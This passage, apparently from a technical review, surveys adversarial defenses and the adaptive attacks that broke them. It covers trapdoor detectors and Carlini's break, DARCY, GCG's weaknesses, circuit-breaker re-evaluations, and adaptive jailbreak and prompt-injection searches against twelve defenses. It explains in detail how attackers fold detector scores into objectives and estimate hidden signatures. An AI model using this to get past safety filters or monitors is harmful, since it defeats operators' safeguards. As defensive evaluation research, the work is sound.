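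### How the trapdoor defense works

The defender picks a label to protect, such as a particular traffic sign, and wants to catch attacks that make the classifier give that label to images of other things. The defense has four steps.

1. The defender chooses a pattern. In the simplest version, this is a 6-by-6-pixel square of random colors in the bottom right corner. Each pixel value $x$ becomes $(1-m)x + mp$, where $p$ is the pattern's value and $m$ is 0.1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, so the square is faint.
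2. The defender adds the pattern to randomly chosen training images, gives these copies the protected label $y_t$, and trains the classifier $F$ on both kinds of image. Training minimizes $\ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda\,\ell(y_t, F(x+\Delta))$, where $y$ is the true label, $x+\Delta$ is the image with the pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.
3. The defender records the trapdoor's signature, $S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x[g(x+\Delta)]$. Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations, the numbers that the network computes for an image, taken just before the softmax. The signature is their average over many images that contain the pattern.
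4. When the classifier gives a new image the protected label, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the signature. This is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The detector rejects the image if the similarity is above a threshold, which the defender sets so that it wrongly rejects a chosen share of ordinary images, usually 5%.

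Attackers use the training method in the second step to plant backdoors, which make a model misbehave whenever an input contains a secret trigger. Here the defender plants a backdoor for attackers' searches to find. After training, adding the pattern to any image makes the model assign it the protected label. A search that minimizes the loss for that label then reaches a wide new minimum close to its starting point.

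The defender protects every label by giving each its own trapdoor, made of five small squares at random positions. Shan and colleagues planted 1,283 trapdoors in a face-recognition network, one for each person it could identify. Across their four classifiers, accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04%.

### What the theorem assumes

Shan and colleagues support the defense with two theorems. The first shows that if the pattern produces the protected label with probability at least $1-\mu$, then so does an adversarial image with nearly the same activations as an image with the pattern. The second covers attackers whose images differ statistically from the defender's, and lowers this bound by the size of that difference.

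Both theorems assume that the activations are similar and show that images resembling the trapdoor will fool the classifier. The detector relies on the converse, that images which fool the classifier will resemble the trapdoor.

In their proof, Shan and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that, for an attacker using gradients, the direction from an image toward its trapdoored version becomes the "major gradient" for reaching the protected label. This is plausible for an attacker who minimizes only the classifier's loss, since training has made the pattern a strong shortcut. But an attacker who adds a term to the loss gets a different gradient. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on experiments for that part of the claim.

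### Detection rates and the first adaptive tests

The experiments covered classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces. With the detector off, six standard attacks produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time in nearly every case. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial images from each attack when set to reject 5% of ordinary images, and at least 88.3% when set to reject 2%.

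Attacks that get around obfuscated gradients did no better. The detector caught at least 97.5% of the images made with BPDA, which replaces a missing gradient with an approximation, and at least 96.3% of those made with SPSA, which measures how the loss changes after small random steps instead of using gradients. Both attacks search the same loss as the others, and the trapdoor is a minimum of that loss. The warning signs for obfuscated gradients would probably not have appeared, because gradient attacks on the classifier worked normally.

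Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defense. They assumed that such an attacker has the classifier's weights but not its training data or the detector. Most of their tests tried to get rid of the trapdoors:

- Removing little-used neurons cut normal accuracy by more than 32%, and adversarial examples found on the reduced network fooled the original less than 4.67% of the time.
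- A substitute model trained on the classifier's answers inherited the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 95% of the examples found on it.
- An attacker who knew the exact pattern trained the network to forget it. On traffic signs, the detector then caught only 7.42% of the new adversarial examples. But across the classifiers tested, such examples fooled the trapdoored network at most 6.7% of the time.
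- Examples found on the original network, from before the defender added trapdoors, worked at most 3% of the time.

These results are weaker evidence for the defense than they appear, because they all depend on transfer from another model. Transfer is unreliable even against undefended networks, particularly when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. An attacker with the trapdoored network's weights doesn't need transfer and can search that network for adversarial examples that avoid the trapdoor.

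### Carlini's partial break

Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break many of the earlier defenses, offered to test this one after a conference had accepted the paper. The attack in Carlini (2020), *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, adds the detector's similarity score to the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell(F(x+\delta),\, y) \;-\; c\,\cos\big(g(x+\delta),\, S_\Delta\big)$$

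The first term rewards a change $\delta$ that moves the classifier away from the true label $y$. The second, weighted by $c$, penalizes activations that resemble the trapdoor's signature. No pixel may change by more than $\epsilon = 8/255$, the limit in the original defense.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a search can end at a trapdoor with a loss of 5 and a similarity of 0.9, at an ordinary adversarial example with a loss of 4 and a similarity of 0.1, or at the unchanged image, where both are 0. With $c = 0$, the trapdoor has the highest score. With $c = 5$, the trapdoor scores $5 - 4.5 = 0.5$ and the ordinary adversarial example scores $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$, so the ordinary example has the highest score. With $c = 50$, both score below zero, so the unchanged image has the highest score. The attacker therefore has to tune the weight $c$. Carlini found that 5 was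 too small and 10 too large, and used 8.

Carlini measured the detector by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random adversarial image higher than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Carlini's attack lowered the AUC to 0.46 with 100 gradient steps.

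With a fixed weight, the attack can still waste effort, for example by continuing to work against the classifier when the image already fools it but the detector still catches it. Carlini's improved version lowers the image's similarity to the signature whenever the image fools the classifier. Otherwise, it raises the classification loss, after removing the part of the gradient that would affect the detector. The AUC then fell to 0.02, meaning the detector almost always scored adversarial images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. It caught none of them even when set to reject 10% of ordinary images.

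Both versions use the trapdoor's signature. Carlini showed that an attacker can estimate it, even if the defender keeps it secret, by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the activations of the resulting images. The average is close to the signature because ordinary attacks end at the trapdoor. The estimate should therefore be more accurate when the trapdoor catches ordinary attacks more reliably.

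The break required no new kind of attack, and Carlini completed it two and a half hours after first opening the code. Shan and colleagues had tried the same weighted objective in their own evaluation without success, and Carlini could not explain why their attempt failed. A defender's failed adaptive attack can therefore be weak evidence of robustness even when it uses the right objective.

### The amended defense

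Shan and colleagues reported the attacks in the final version of their paper and proposed two changes to the defense. Each label would have several trapdoors, and the detector would compare only a random sample of the network's neurons, which the defender could redraw at any time.

Shan and colleagues tested the changes on handwritten digits. An attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original defense, counting only images that got past the detector. When the detector used a random 5% of the neurons, this fell to 40%. Extra trapdoors changed this attacker's success rate only slightly. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signatures, the two changes together brought the success rate below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary. A 40% attack success rate is also poor for a defense with originally reported detection rates of 94%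 or more.

Carlini called the break partial because it covered only the original version of the defense, not the amended one. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) generalized the alternating attack and used it on a version with random neuron sampling. An attack counted as successful if the image got a randomly chosen wrong label and escaped a detector that rejected 5% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 0.01, the success rate was 100%, compared with 2% in the original evaluation. The defense's developers confirmed that the images evaded detection.

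*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a different attack the same year. It looks for an adversarial image whose activations match those of ordinary images with the target label. It also moves away from the adversarial examples the attacker used earlier to probe the detector. He, Zhu and colleagues report that the attack got past several variants of the defense.

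The original result still holds only against attackers who run a standard attack without adjusting it to the defense. Later summaries don't always make this limit clear. The entry on trapdoors in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim of accurate detection but mentions none of the successful attacks.

A theoretical result gives another way to judge such claims. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an image, the new classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ for an image the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no extra training data, and researchers don't know how to get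 much more robustness from computation alone. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

Tramèr did not examine the trapdoor defense, but the same calculation gives a rough figure for it. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed at most 2.7% of the examples from attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and it wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary images. The classifier that Bryniarski and colleagues tested mislabeled 13% of ordinary images. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves about 79% at the claimed limit of 8/255. This would imply a classifier with 79% accuracy under attack at 4/255, equal to the best result known in 2021. The claim was not impossible, but it would have meant that adding a few faint squares to an ordinary network's training data worked as well as methods developed over years of research on adversarial training.

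### DARCY: several trapdoors in a text classifier

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) applied the idea to text classifiers, such as those that label film reviews positive or negative. Its defense, DARCY, is aimed at universal triggers, short phrases that make a classifier give a chosen label to almost any text containing them. The search for a trigger resembles GCG. It starts from a neutral phrase and replaces one token at a time to minimize the classifier's average loss for the chosen label over many texts. On film reviews, two-token triggers reduced one classifier's accuracy to below 2%.

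DARCY's trapdoors are words. For each label, the defender searches for words that push texts from other classes as far as possible from those classes in the network's last layer. The search also keeps words for the same label close in meaning and words for different labels far apart. The defender then adds these words to a sample of training texts with the protected label and trains the classifier on the mixture. A second small network learns to recognize trapdoored texts from the classifier's last layer rather than by matching exact words, because an attacker's trigger search may settle on a word close to the trapdoor.

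Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, DARCY reached an AUC of 99% in most cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary texts on average. When Le and colleagues tested attackers who knew more or used a different search method, the number of trapdoors mattered a great deal.

One attacker skipped the 20 most promising tokens at each step to avoid conspicuous minima. On film reviews with a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older type of language network, a single trapdoor per label caught 50.4% of these attacks and five caught 87.6%. Another attacker collected ten triggers, treated them as likely trapdoors and trained an imitation of the detector to learn how to evade it. This reduced detection to almost zero when there was one trapdoor per label, but with ten or more, DARCY caught over 98% of the attacks, because the searches kept ending at the same few trapdoors and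 the attacker learned little about the rest. When the attacker combined both methods, 30 trapdoors per label were enough to keep detection high.

The attacker with access to the real detector was much more successful because it included the detector in the trigger search, as Carlini had done for images. Detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors. Le and colleagues concluded that access to the detector is the key to attacking such defenses.

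*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) presents IndisUAT, a stronger attack based on the same principle. IndisUAT first records how DARCY's detector responds to ordinary texts. During the trigger search, it discards any candidate that makes the detector respond differently, then picks the remaining candidate that misleads the classifier most. The table gives the results on film reviews with five trapdoors per label. CNN stands for convolutional neural network, and BERT is a larger language model from 2018.

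| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under ordinary triggers | Ordinary triggers detected | Accuracy under IndisUAT | IndisUAT detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 77.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 24.5% | 36.1% |
| CNN | 75.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| BERT | 81.1% | 64.4% | 91.7% | 15.5% | 49.8% |

The detection rates for the RNN and BERT overstate how well the defense still worked, because the detector also flagged 19.6% of ordinary texts for the RNN and 30.5% for BERT. Across all four datasets, detection fell by at least 40.8 percentage points for the RNN and 90.6 for the CNN.

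Peng and colleagues describe IndisUAT as a black-box attack, but it runs the detector on every candidate trigger. It therefore resembles attacks with detector access, which Le and colleagues had already found dangerous, more than the attacks DARCY had withstood. Adding trapdoors is not a complete answer either, since the CNN's accuracy fell by 34.64% with 50 of them.

### When a decoy works

A search compares inputs only by their values under its objective. If a decoy and a real solution have the same value, the search ends at whichever it reaches first, and the defender can make sure that this is usually the decoy. The decoy therefore works only until the attacker can compute a quantity that differs between the two and adds it to the objective.

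Trapdoor defenses are especially exposed because their detector works only if trapdoored inputs differ measurably from ordinary ones. An attacker who obtains the detector, or a good imitation of it, can use the same measurement to avoid trapdoored inputs. The defense then depends on keeping the detector secret, but any service that visibly rejects inputs reveals something about the detector.

More decoys make the detector harder to imitate from the decoys alone, which explains DARCY's success against the attacker who had collected ten triggers. However, an attacker can also start from ordinary inputs. He et al. and Peng et al. searched for attacks that look ordinary to the detector. This search requires no list of the decoys, so hiding extra ones offers much less protection against it.

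The attack also depends on there being adversarial examples away from the decoys. Carlini's attack found them within the original limit on pixel changes, so training the trapdoor into the network had left plenty in place. Avoiding decoys can still weaken an attack. On the RNN, IndisUAT reduced accuracy only to 24.5%, while ordinary triggers had reduced it to zero, which suggests that the most damaging triggers were also the easiest to detect.

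Some decoys, such as those that TrapSuffix plants in language models, don't need a detector, so the attacker has no signature to estimate. But the attacker can tell from the model's answer whether the attack worked, and can include that in the attack's objective.

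## Language-model defenses overrated because the attack was weak

Trapdoor defenses look strong because they misdirect the attack search. Many language-model defenses have looked strong simply because their developers tested them with a search that often fails even on undefended models, or with a fixed list of known attacks and no search.

### Why token search is weak

GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for a suffix. If one position holds a token with embedding $e_i$, GCG in effect estimates the loss after swapping in a token with embedding $e_v$ as

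$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v - e_i)$$

Other tokens' embeddings are often too far from $e_i$ for this estimate to be accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a related search to find tokens that make models malfunction, says this is why GCG needs large batches of candidates.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes another flaw in the ranking. A swap's estimated improvement depends on how far it moves the embedding as well as how directly it points downhill. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$, at a rate of 1 per unit. One swap moves the embedding by $(1, 0)$ and another by $(2, 4)$. The estimated improvements are 1 and 2, so GCG prefers the second swap. But that swap moves the embedding about 4.5 units, mostly sideways, and the estimate is least reliable over long distances.

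*ADAPT* measures how much the ranking helps when searching for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model. The top-ranked tokens accounted for more than their share of the swaps that lowered the loss. In the middle ranks, though, the improving swaps were spread almost evenly, so the estimate missed many of them. It also favored certain common tokens and undervalued others. The numbers might differ for jailbreaks, but GCG uses the same estimate there.

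### A low loss without a jailbreak

Even with better estimates, GCG would still minimize the wrong quantity. Its loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with a fixed compliant opening. *Don't Say No* (2024) ran GCG for 500 steps and sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the one that jailbroke the model most often. The paper suggests this is because the average loss over the opening can be low even when the first few tokens, which strongly affect the rest of the answer, are still unlikely.

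The model can also produce the whole opening and then give a harmless answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a suffix that made Google's Gemma model more than 60% likely to start with the desired opening, after which it wrote nothing harmful. The loss is therefore inconsistent in the sense Tramèr and colleagues used for image attacks, because a better value does not always mean a stronger attack.

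Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the expected harmfulness of the model's answers:

$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer the model might give, and $R$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1. At each step, the attack collects up to four answers and scores them. It then looks for token swaps that make the more harmful answers more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. The fixed opening is still one of the four, because the model rarely produces anything harmful by itself early in the search.

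They ran GCG with each objective and otherwise default settings on 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge. The table shows the share of requests for which the judge classified the model's most likely answer as harmful.

| Model | Fixed opening | Expected harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
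| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The same judge guided the new search and scored its results, so some of the gain could come from answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues looked through random examples and saw no systematic problem of this kind.

They also tried proposing swaps at random on Llama 3. This worked worse than the other ways of proposing them, so the gradient carries some information. But random swaps still did much better than ordinary GCG when the new objective chose among them, so GCG's loss was apparently a bigger weakness than its gradient on this model.

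Token search also had a lot of room to improve without a new kind of loss. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents had access to 33 published token searches and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Of 40 harmful requests, the best published method got 47.5% classified as safe, and the agents' best method got 80%.

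The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. An attack succeeded if it made the model output a chosen word. The agents' best methods succeeded on 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automated tuning. The agents had developed these methods on other models and for a different task, mostly by recombining and tuning existing techniques. The agents' few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local minima.

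These gains show how much a standard GCG test can overstate a model's robustness. Llama 3 appeared to resist attacks on 65% of the requests, but changing the attack's objective reduced that to 27% with the model unchanged.

### What circuit breakers do to a model

Several teams have re-evaluated circuit breakers, a defense that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They wanted to do more than train a model to refuse, because a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still elicit anything the model is able to write. Their method, representation rerouting, changes the model's internal activations so that when it starts a harmful answer, it produces incoherent text or a refusal instead.

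The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on two sets of text. One set contains harmful answers, $x_s$, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals, $x_r$. With $h$ for the original model's activations and $h_{cb}$ for those of the trained copy, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\, h_{cb}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \|h(x_r) - h_{cb}(x_r)\|_2$$

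The first loss reaches zero when the new activations for harmful text are perpendicular to the old ones. The second penalizes changes to the activations for other text. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are equal. To train on the internal states that follow a successful jailbreak, the developers removed the harmful request from training examples and kept the harmful answer.

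They then gave the trained Llama 3 the first words of a harmful answer and compared its activations with the original model's. Before the trained model had generated anything itself, its activations diverged sharply from the original's, starting at layer 10, the first of two layers where they had applied the method. Its activations often became much larger too.

Across nine attacks and a test with plain harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. These figures come from HarmBench's judge, with manual checks. Scores on standard capability tests fell by less than 1%.

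Representation rerouting is meant to stop harmful answers, but it probably also disturbs attack search. GCG computes the probability of each token in its target opening given the earlier ones. If those earlier tokens trigger the rerouting, the probabilities of later tokens and the gradient both depend on scrambled activations. A suffix close to a working jailbreak might then have a loss no lower than that of a useless one. An attack that aimed for a different answer could avoid this.

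*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post published a few days after the developers released their code, gives some evidence for this. It found the Llama 3 version moderately vulnerable when the search aimed for the first line of an actual answer instead of a promise to help. This test covered a single request, and the search succeeded with the fourth target tried. An attack guided by internal activations broke the model easily.

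The post also reports that the defense raised refusals from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Zou, Phan and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on ordinary conversations. Some of the protection may therefore come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request.

### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

An attacker with the model's weights can avoid the difficulties of token search by optimizing the embeddings directly. Embeddings are continuous, so ordinary gradient descent works on them, though the result usually corresponds to no real text. If the size of the change is unlimited, such an attack should nearly always succeed, and a lower success rate is one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs.

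The original evaluation of circuit breakers contained this sign. Its embedding attack succeeded on 92.1% of requests for the ordinary Mistral model and 80.4% for Llama 3, but on only 15.7% and 9.6% after the defense was added. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the attack:

- They replaced the optimizer with one that uses only the sign of the gradient, because the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate.
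- They started from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead of a row of "x" tokens. From the old starting point, the model often produced the target opening and then continued with more x's.
- They generated an answer after every five steps, 20 in total for each request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
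|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes added no computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune the attack's settings. The rise to 100% is less striking, because the attack has more chances to succeed with 20 answers than with one. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers that the judge had called harmful and found that one was not, though other answers to the same request were. They also checked 20 answers that the judge had called harmless and found that three were harmful.

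The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so it shows only that the low original figures came from a weak attack, not that the defense makes a model weaker. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) similarly reports that a single set of embeddings, used for all requests, jailbroke the circuit-breaker model on 95% of a harmful test set. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which concerns another defense based on activations, treats these two results as the standard for evaluating new defenses of this type.

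Supporters of circuit breakers can reasonably reply that people who use a hosted model can send only text, so they can't carry out an embedding attack. Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack is unrealistically strong for such models and matters mostly for models with public weights. An embedding attack also doesn't measure how much work a defense adds for attackers who can send only text. A defense can be useful even if it can still be broken, for example if an attacker needs four times as many GCG runs per success and has to choose a target by hand for each request.

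Embedding attacks do test a stronger claim, however. Zou, Phan and colleagues presented their method as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. The embedding attacks found inputs that still produced such outputs, so the model still had that ability. This result does not settle whether an attacker could elicit those outputs with text.

### Reaching the same outputs with text

Geisler and colleagues tested their expected-harmfulness objective on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests, and their attack succeeded on 23%. Their success rate rose to 50% when they started the search from harmful answers already obtained from the undefended model. The 50% figure covers only requests for which ordinary GCG had worked on the undefended model, so comparing it with the 2% overstates the gain. On some of these requests, the model also began to stutter late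 in its answer.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), from researchers at the Technical University of Munich, introduced a stronger attack called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). IHO trains an attacker model that writes prompts and has access only to the target's answers. A judge scores the answers, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those whose answers scored high. The improved attacker then writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

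The researchers compared IHO with GCG on Llama 3 and on three defended versions of it. Latent adversarial training makes a model withstand disturbances to its activations, and continuous adversarial training does the same for its embeddings. Each attack could generate 512 answers per request and succeeded if the judge scored at least one of them above 0.8 out of 1.

| Llama 3 8B | GCG | IHO |
|---|---|---|
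| No added defense | 53% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 57% |

The table's results are for the 60 requests used to train the attacker model. On 40 other requests, IHO succeeded against circuit breakers 72% of the time, though those requests were probably somewhat easier.

Circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate by 53 percentage points and IHO's by 11. The difference suggests that the defense mostly made successful inputs harder for GCG to find, since removing most of those inputs should have reduced both rates steeply.

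The real protection is probably larger than 11 points, though. One of the researchers checked a sample of the answers, without knowing which attack or defense had produced each one, and found many that the judge had wrongly accepted. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated success rate most for circuit breakers. In the worst case, the judge had overstated success by 213%. IHO still did clearly better than the untrained attacker it started from.

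### Twelve defenses against stronger attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on circuit breakers and eleven other defenses. Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, while others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. They fall into four groups:

- *Prompting.* Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds an instruction that its developers optimized to prevent harmful answers.
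- *Training.* Circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore injected instructions.
- *Filtering.* Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen text for attacks.
- *Secret knowledge.* Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the input, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same actions again, MELON concludes that the instructions came from the data.

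Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense. They used GCG, a gradient search, only against RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. For their reinforcement-learning attack, they gave an attacker model the method section of the defense's paper, then trained it through 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. In their evolutionary search, a language model rewrote promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

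The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. It made StruQ's model produce the attacker's chosen words in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. GCG's token search reached 96% against RPO, so token search can work well against some defenses. The evolutionary search reached a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported 2% for fixed attacks.

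The researchers tested the other seven defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the evolutionary search against agents built on two commercial models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
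|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defense, so any defense tested against it on that model would have appeared perfect, including one that did nothing.

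Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini to about half. PIGuard was also the strongest defense on Gemini, but it lowered the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues made only one run per case, but they believe several independent runs would achieve a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too.

An evaluation can overrate a defense if it stops too early or if the attacker doesn't know how the defense works. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker model's early attempts all failed with uniformly low scores. Midway through training it found a few prompts that partly worked, and it improved quickly after that. An evaluation that stopped before that point would have reported a strong defense. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defense. It reached 95% when the researchers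 added a description of how MELON works, because it could then write instructions that applied only during the real run.

### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with their evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while contest participants together broke all 29.

This comparison favors the participants, since up to several hundred people attempted each case and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The researchers also note that participants' effort varied between cases.

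Even so, people found working attacks on all nine cases that the search had missed. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to try.

### Fixed test sets and misled searches

These defenses were overrated because they were tested with weak attacks, not because they misled an attack search. A fixed set of attacks uses no feedback that a defense could corrupt. MetaSecAlign's 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo came from such a test, and it showed only that the model resisted prompts written beforehand. If a developer trains a defense on similar prompts, the result may not even carry over to new wording. Any competent search would expose the problem.

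Data Sentinel had been tested against attack searches, including GCG, and its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that developers usually run such searches with small budgets and without adapting them to the defense. When a test is weak for these reasons, it needs a better objective, more attempts and an attacker who has read the defense's paper.

Circuit breakers are the language-model defense that most resembles image classifiers with obfuscated gradients. An embedding attack that worked on undefended models mostly failed on defended ones, but changing its optimizer and starting point restored much of its success. Among text attacks, GCG's success rate fell from 53% to zero, while a search that used different feedback lost far less. Circuit breakers weren't designed to mislead attack search. The attacks were also weak to begin with, so the evidence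 can't show how much of their failure came from that weakness and how much from the defense misleading the search.

Testers can help separate these cases by running several different searches on the model with and without the defense. If the defense lowers every search's success rate by a similar amount, it has probably made working attacks rarer. If one search succeeds far less often and another hardly changes, the defense has probably interfered with the first one's feedback.

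An attacker can also get feedback from a model other than its target. The IHO researchers attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model protected by a content filter, with 128 attempts per request. A judge scored the attacks as successful on 85.0% of requests when the attacker model was trained directly on GLM, and on 92.5% when it was trained on the less robust Qwen2.5-32B and then used against GLM. The researchers suspect that Qwen failed more often and so gave the attacker more successes to learn from. But attackers trained on weakly protected models did poorly against much more robust ones.

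### Defenses that have held up so far

Some developers have reported good results against adaptive attacks since then. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a system that checks prompts before a model answers. Its developers tested it on Qwen2.5-72B with 100 harmful requests and three automated attacks that could react to the defended system's answers. The least successful attack, LLM-Fuzzer, had a 4% success rate. Another attack, PAIR, used Vicuna-13B to write its prompts, a much older and smaller model than Qwen2.5-72B. The developers acknowledge that stronger adaptive searches can still find weaknesses.

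*SelfGrader* (2026) presents a jailbreak detector that relies on a language model's token probabilities. A random search for suffixes that would make the detector allow a harmful prompt had a 0% success rate. This test is more informative than a fixed set of jailbreaks because the search targeted the detector itself. But random search works by building on small improvements, and it may have found none here. An attacker model trained against the detector would be a harder test.

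Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defenses, such as CaMeL, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. In these systems, an agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted data, so instructions hidden in the data cannot add actions, however well an attacker searches. But this protection works only for tasks that the agent can plan in advance, which makes the agent noticeably less useful.

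## Decoy minima planted for suffix search in language models

TrapSuffix deliberately disrupts attack search by planting decoy minima in a language model for searches such as GCG to find, whereas circuit breakers may have disrupted it as a side effect. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that TrapSuffix cuts the average attack success rate from 53% to about 1%. The lower figure leaves out most of the jailbreaks that still worked, and the experiments do not show that the decoys caused the rest of the drop.

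### Trap tokens and paired prompts

Du and colleagues want every suffix search either to settle on a suffix that does not work or to find one that works but contains a token the defender planted to identify the prompt as an attack.

The defender first picks 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text. The vocabularies of Qwen and Llama, for example, have one token for "String" with a space before it and another for "String" without one. The version without a space is a good candidate because it is rare in prose, though it is common in some programming languages, such as Java. Vicuna splits text differently, so the researchers chose rare tokens for it directly.

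The defender then fine-tunes the model on pairs of prompts that ask the same harmful question. One prompt ends with an ordinary suffix, $S$, and the other with a trap suffix, $S'$, and the aim is for the model to treat the two differently. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains extra ones, here about 0.1% of the total or less. Between these pairs, the model also trains on ordinary instructions and answers to preserve its general abilities.

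### The four trap losses

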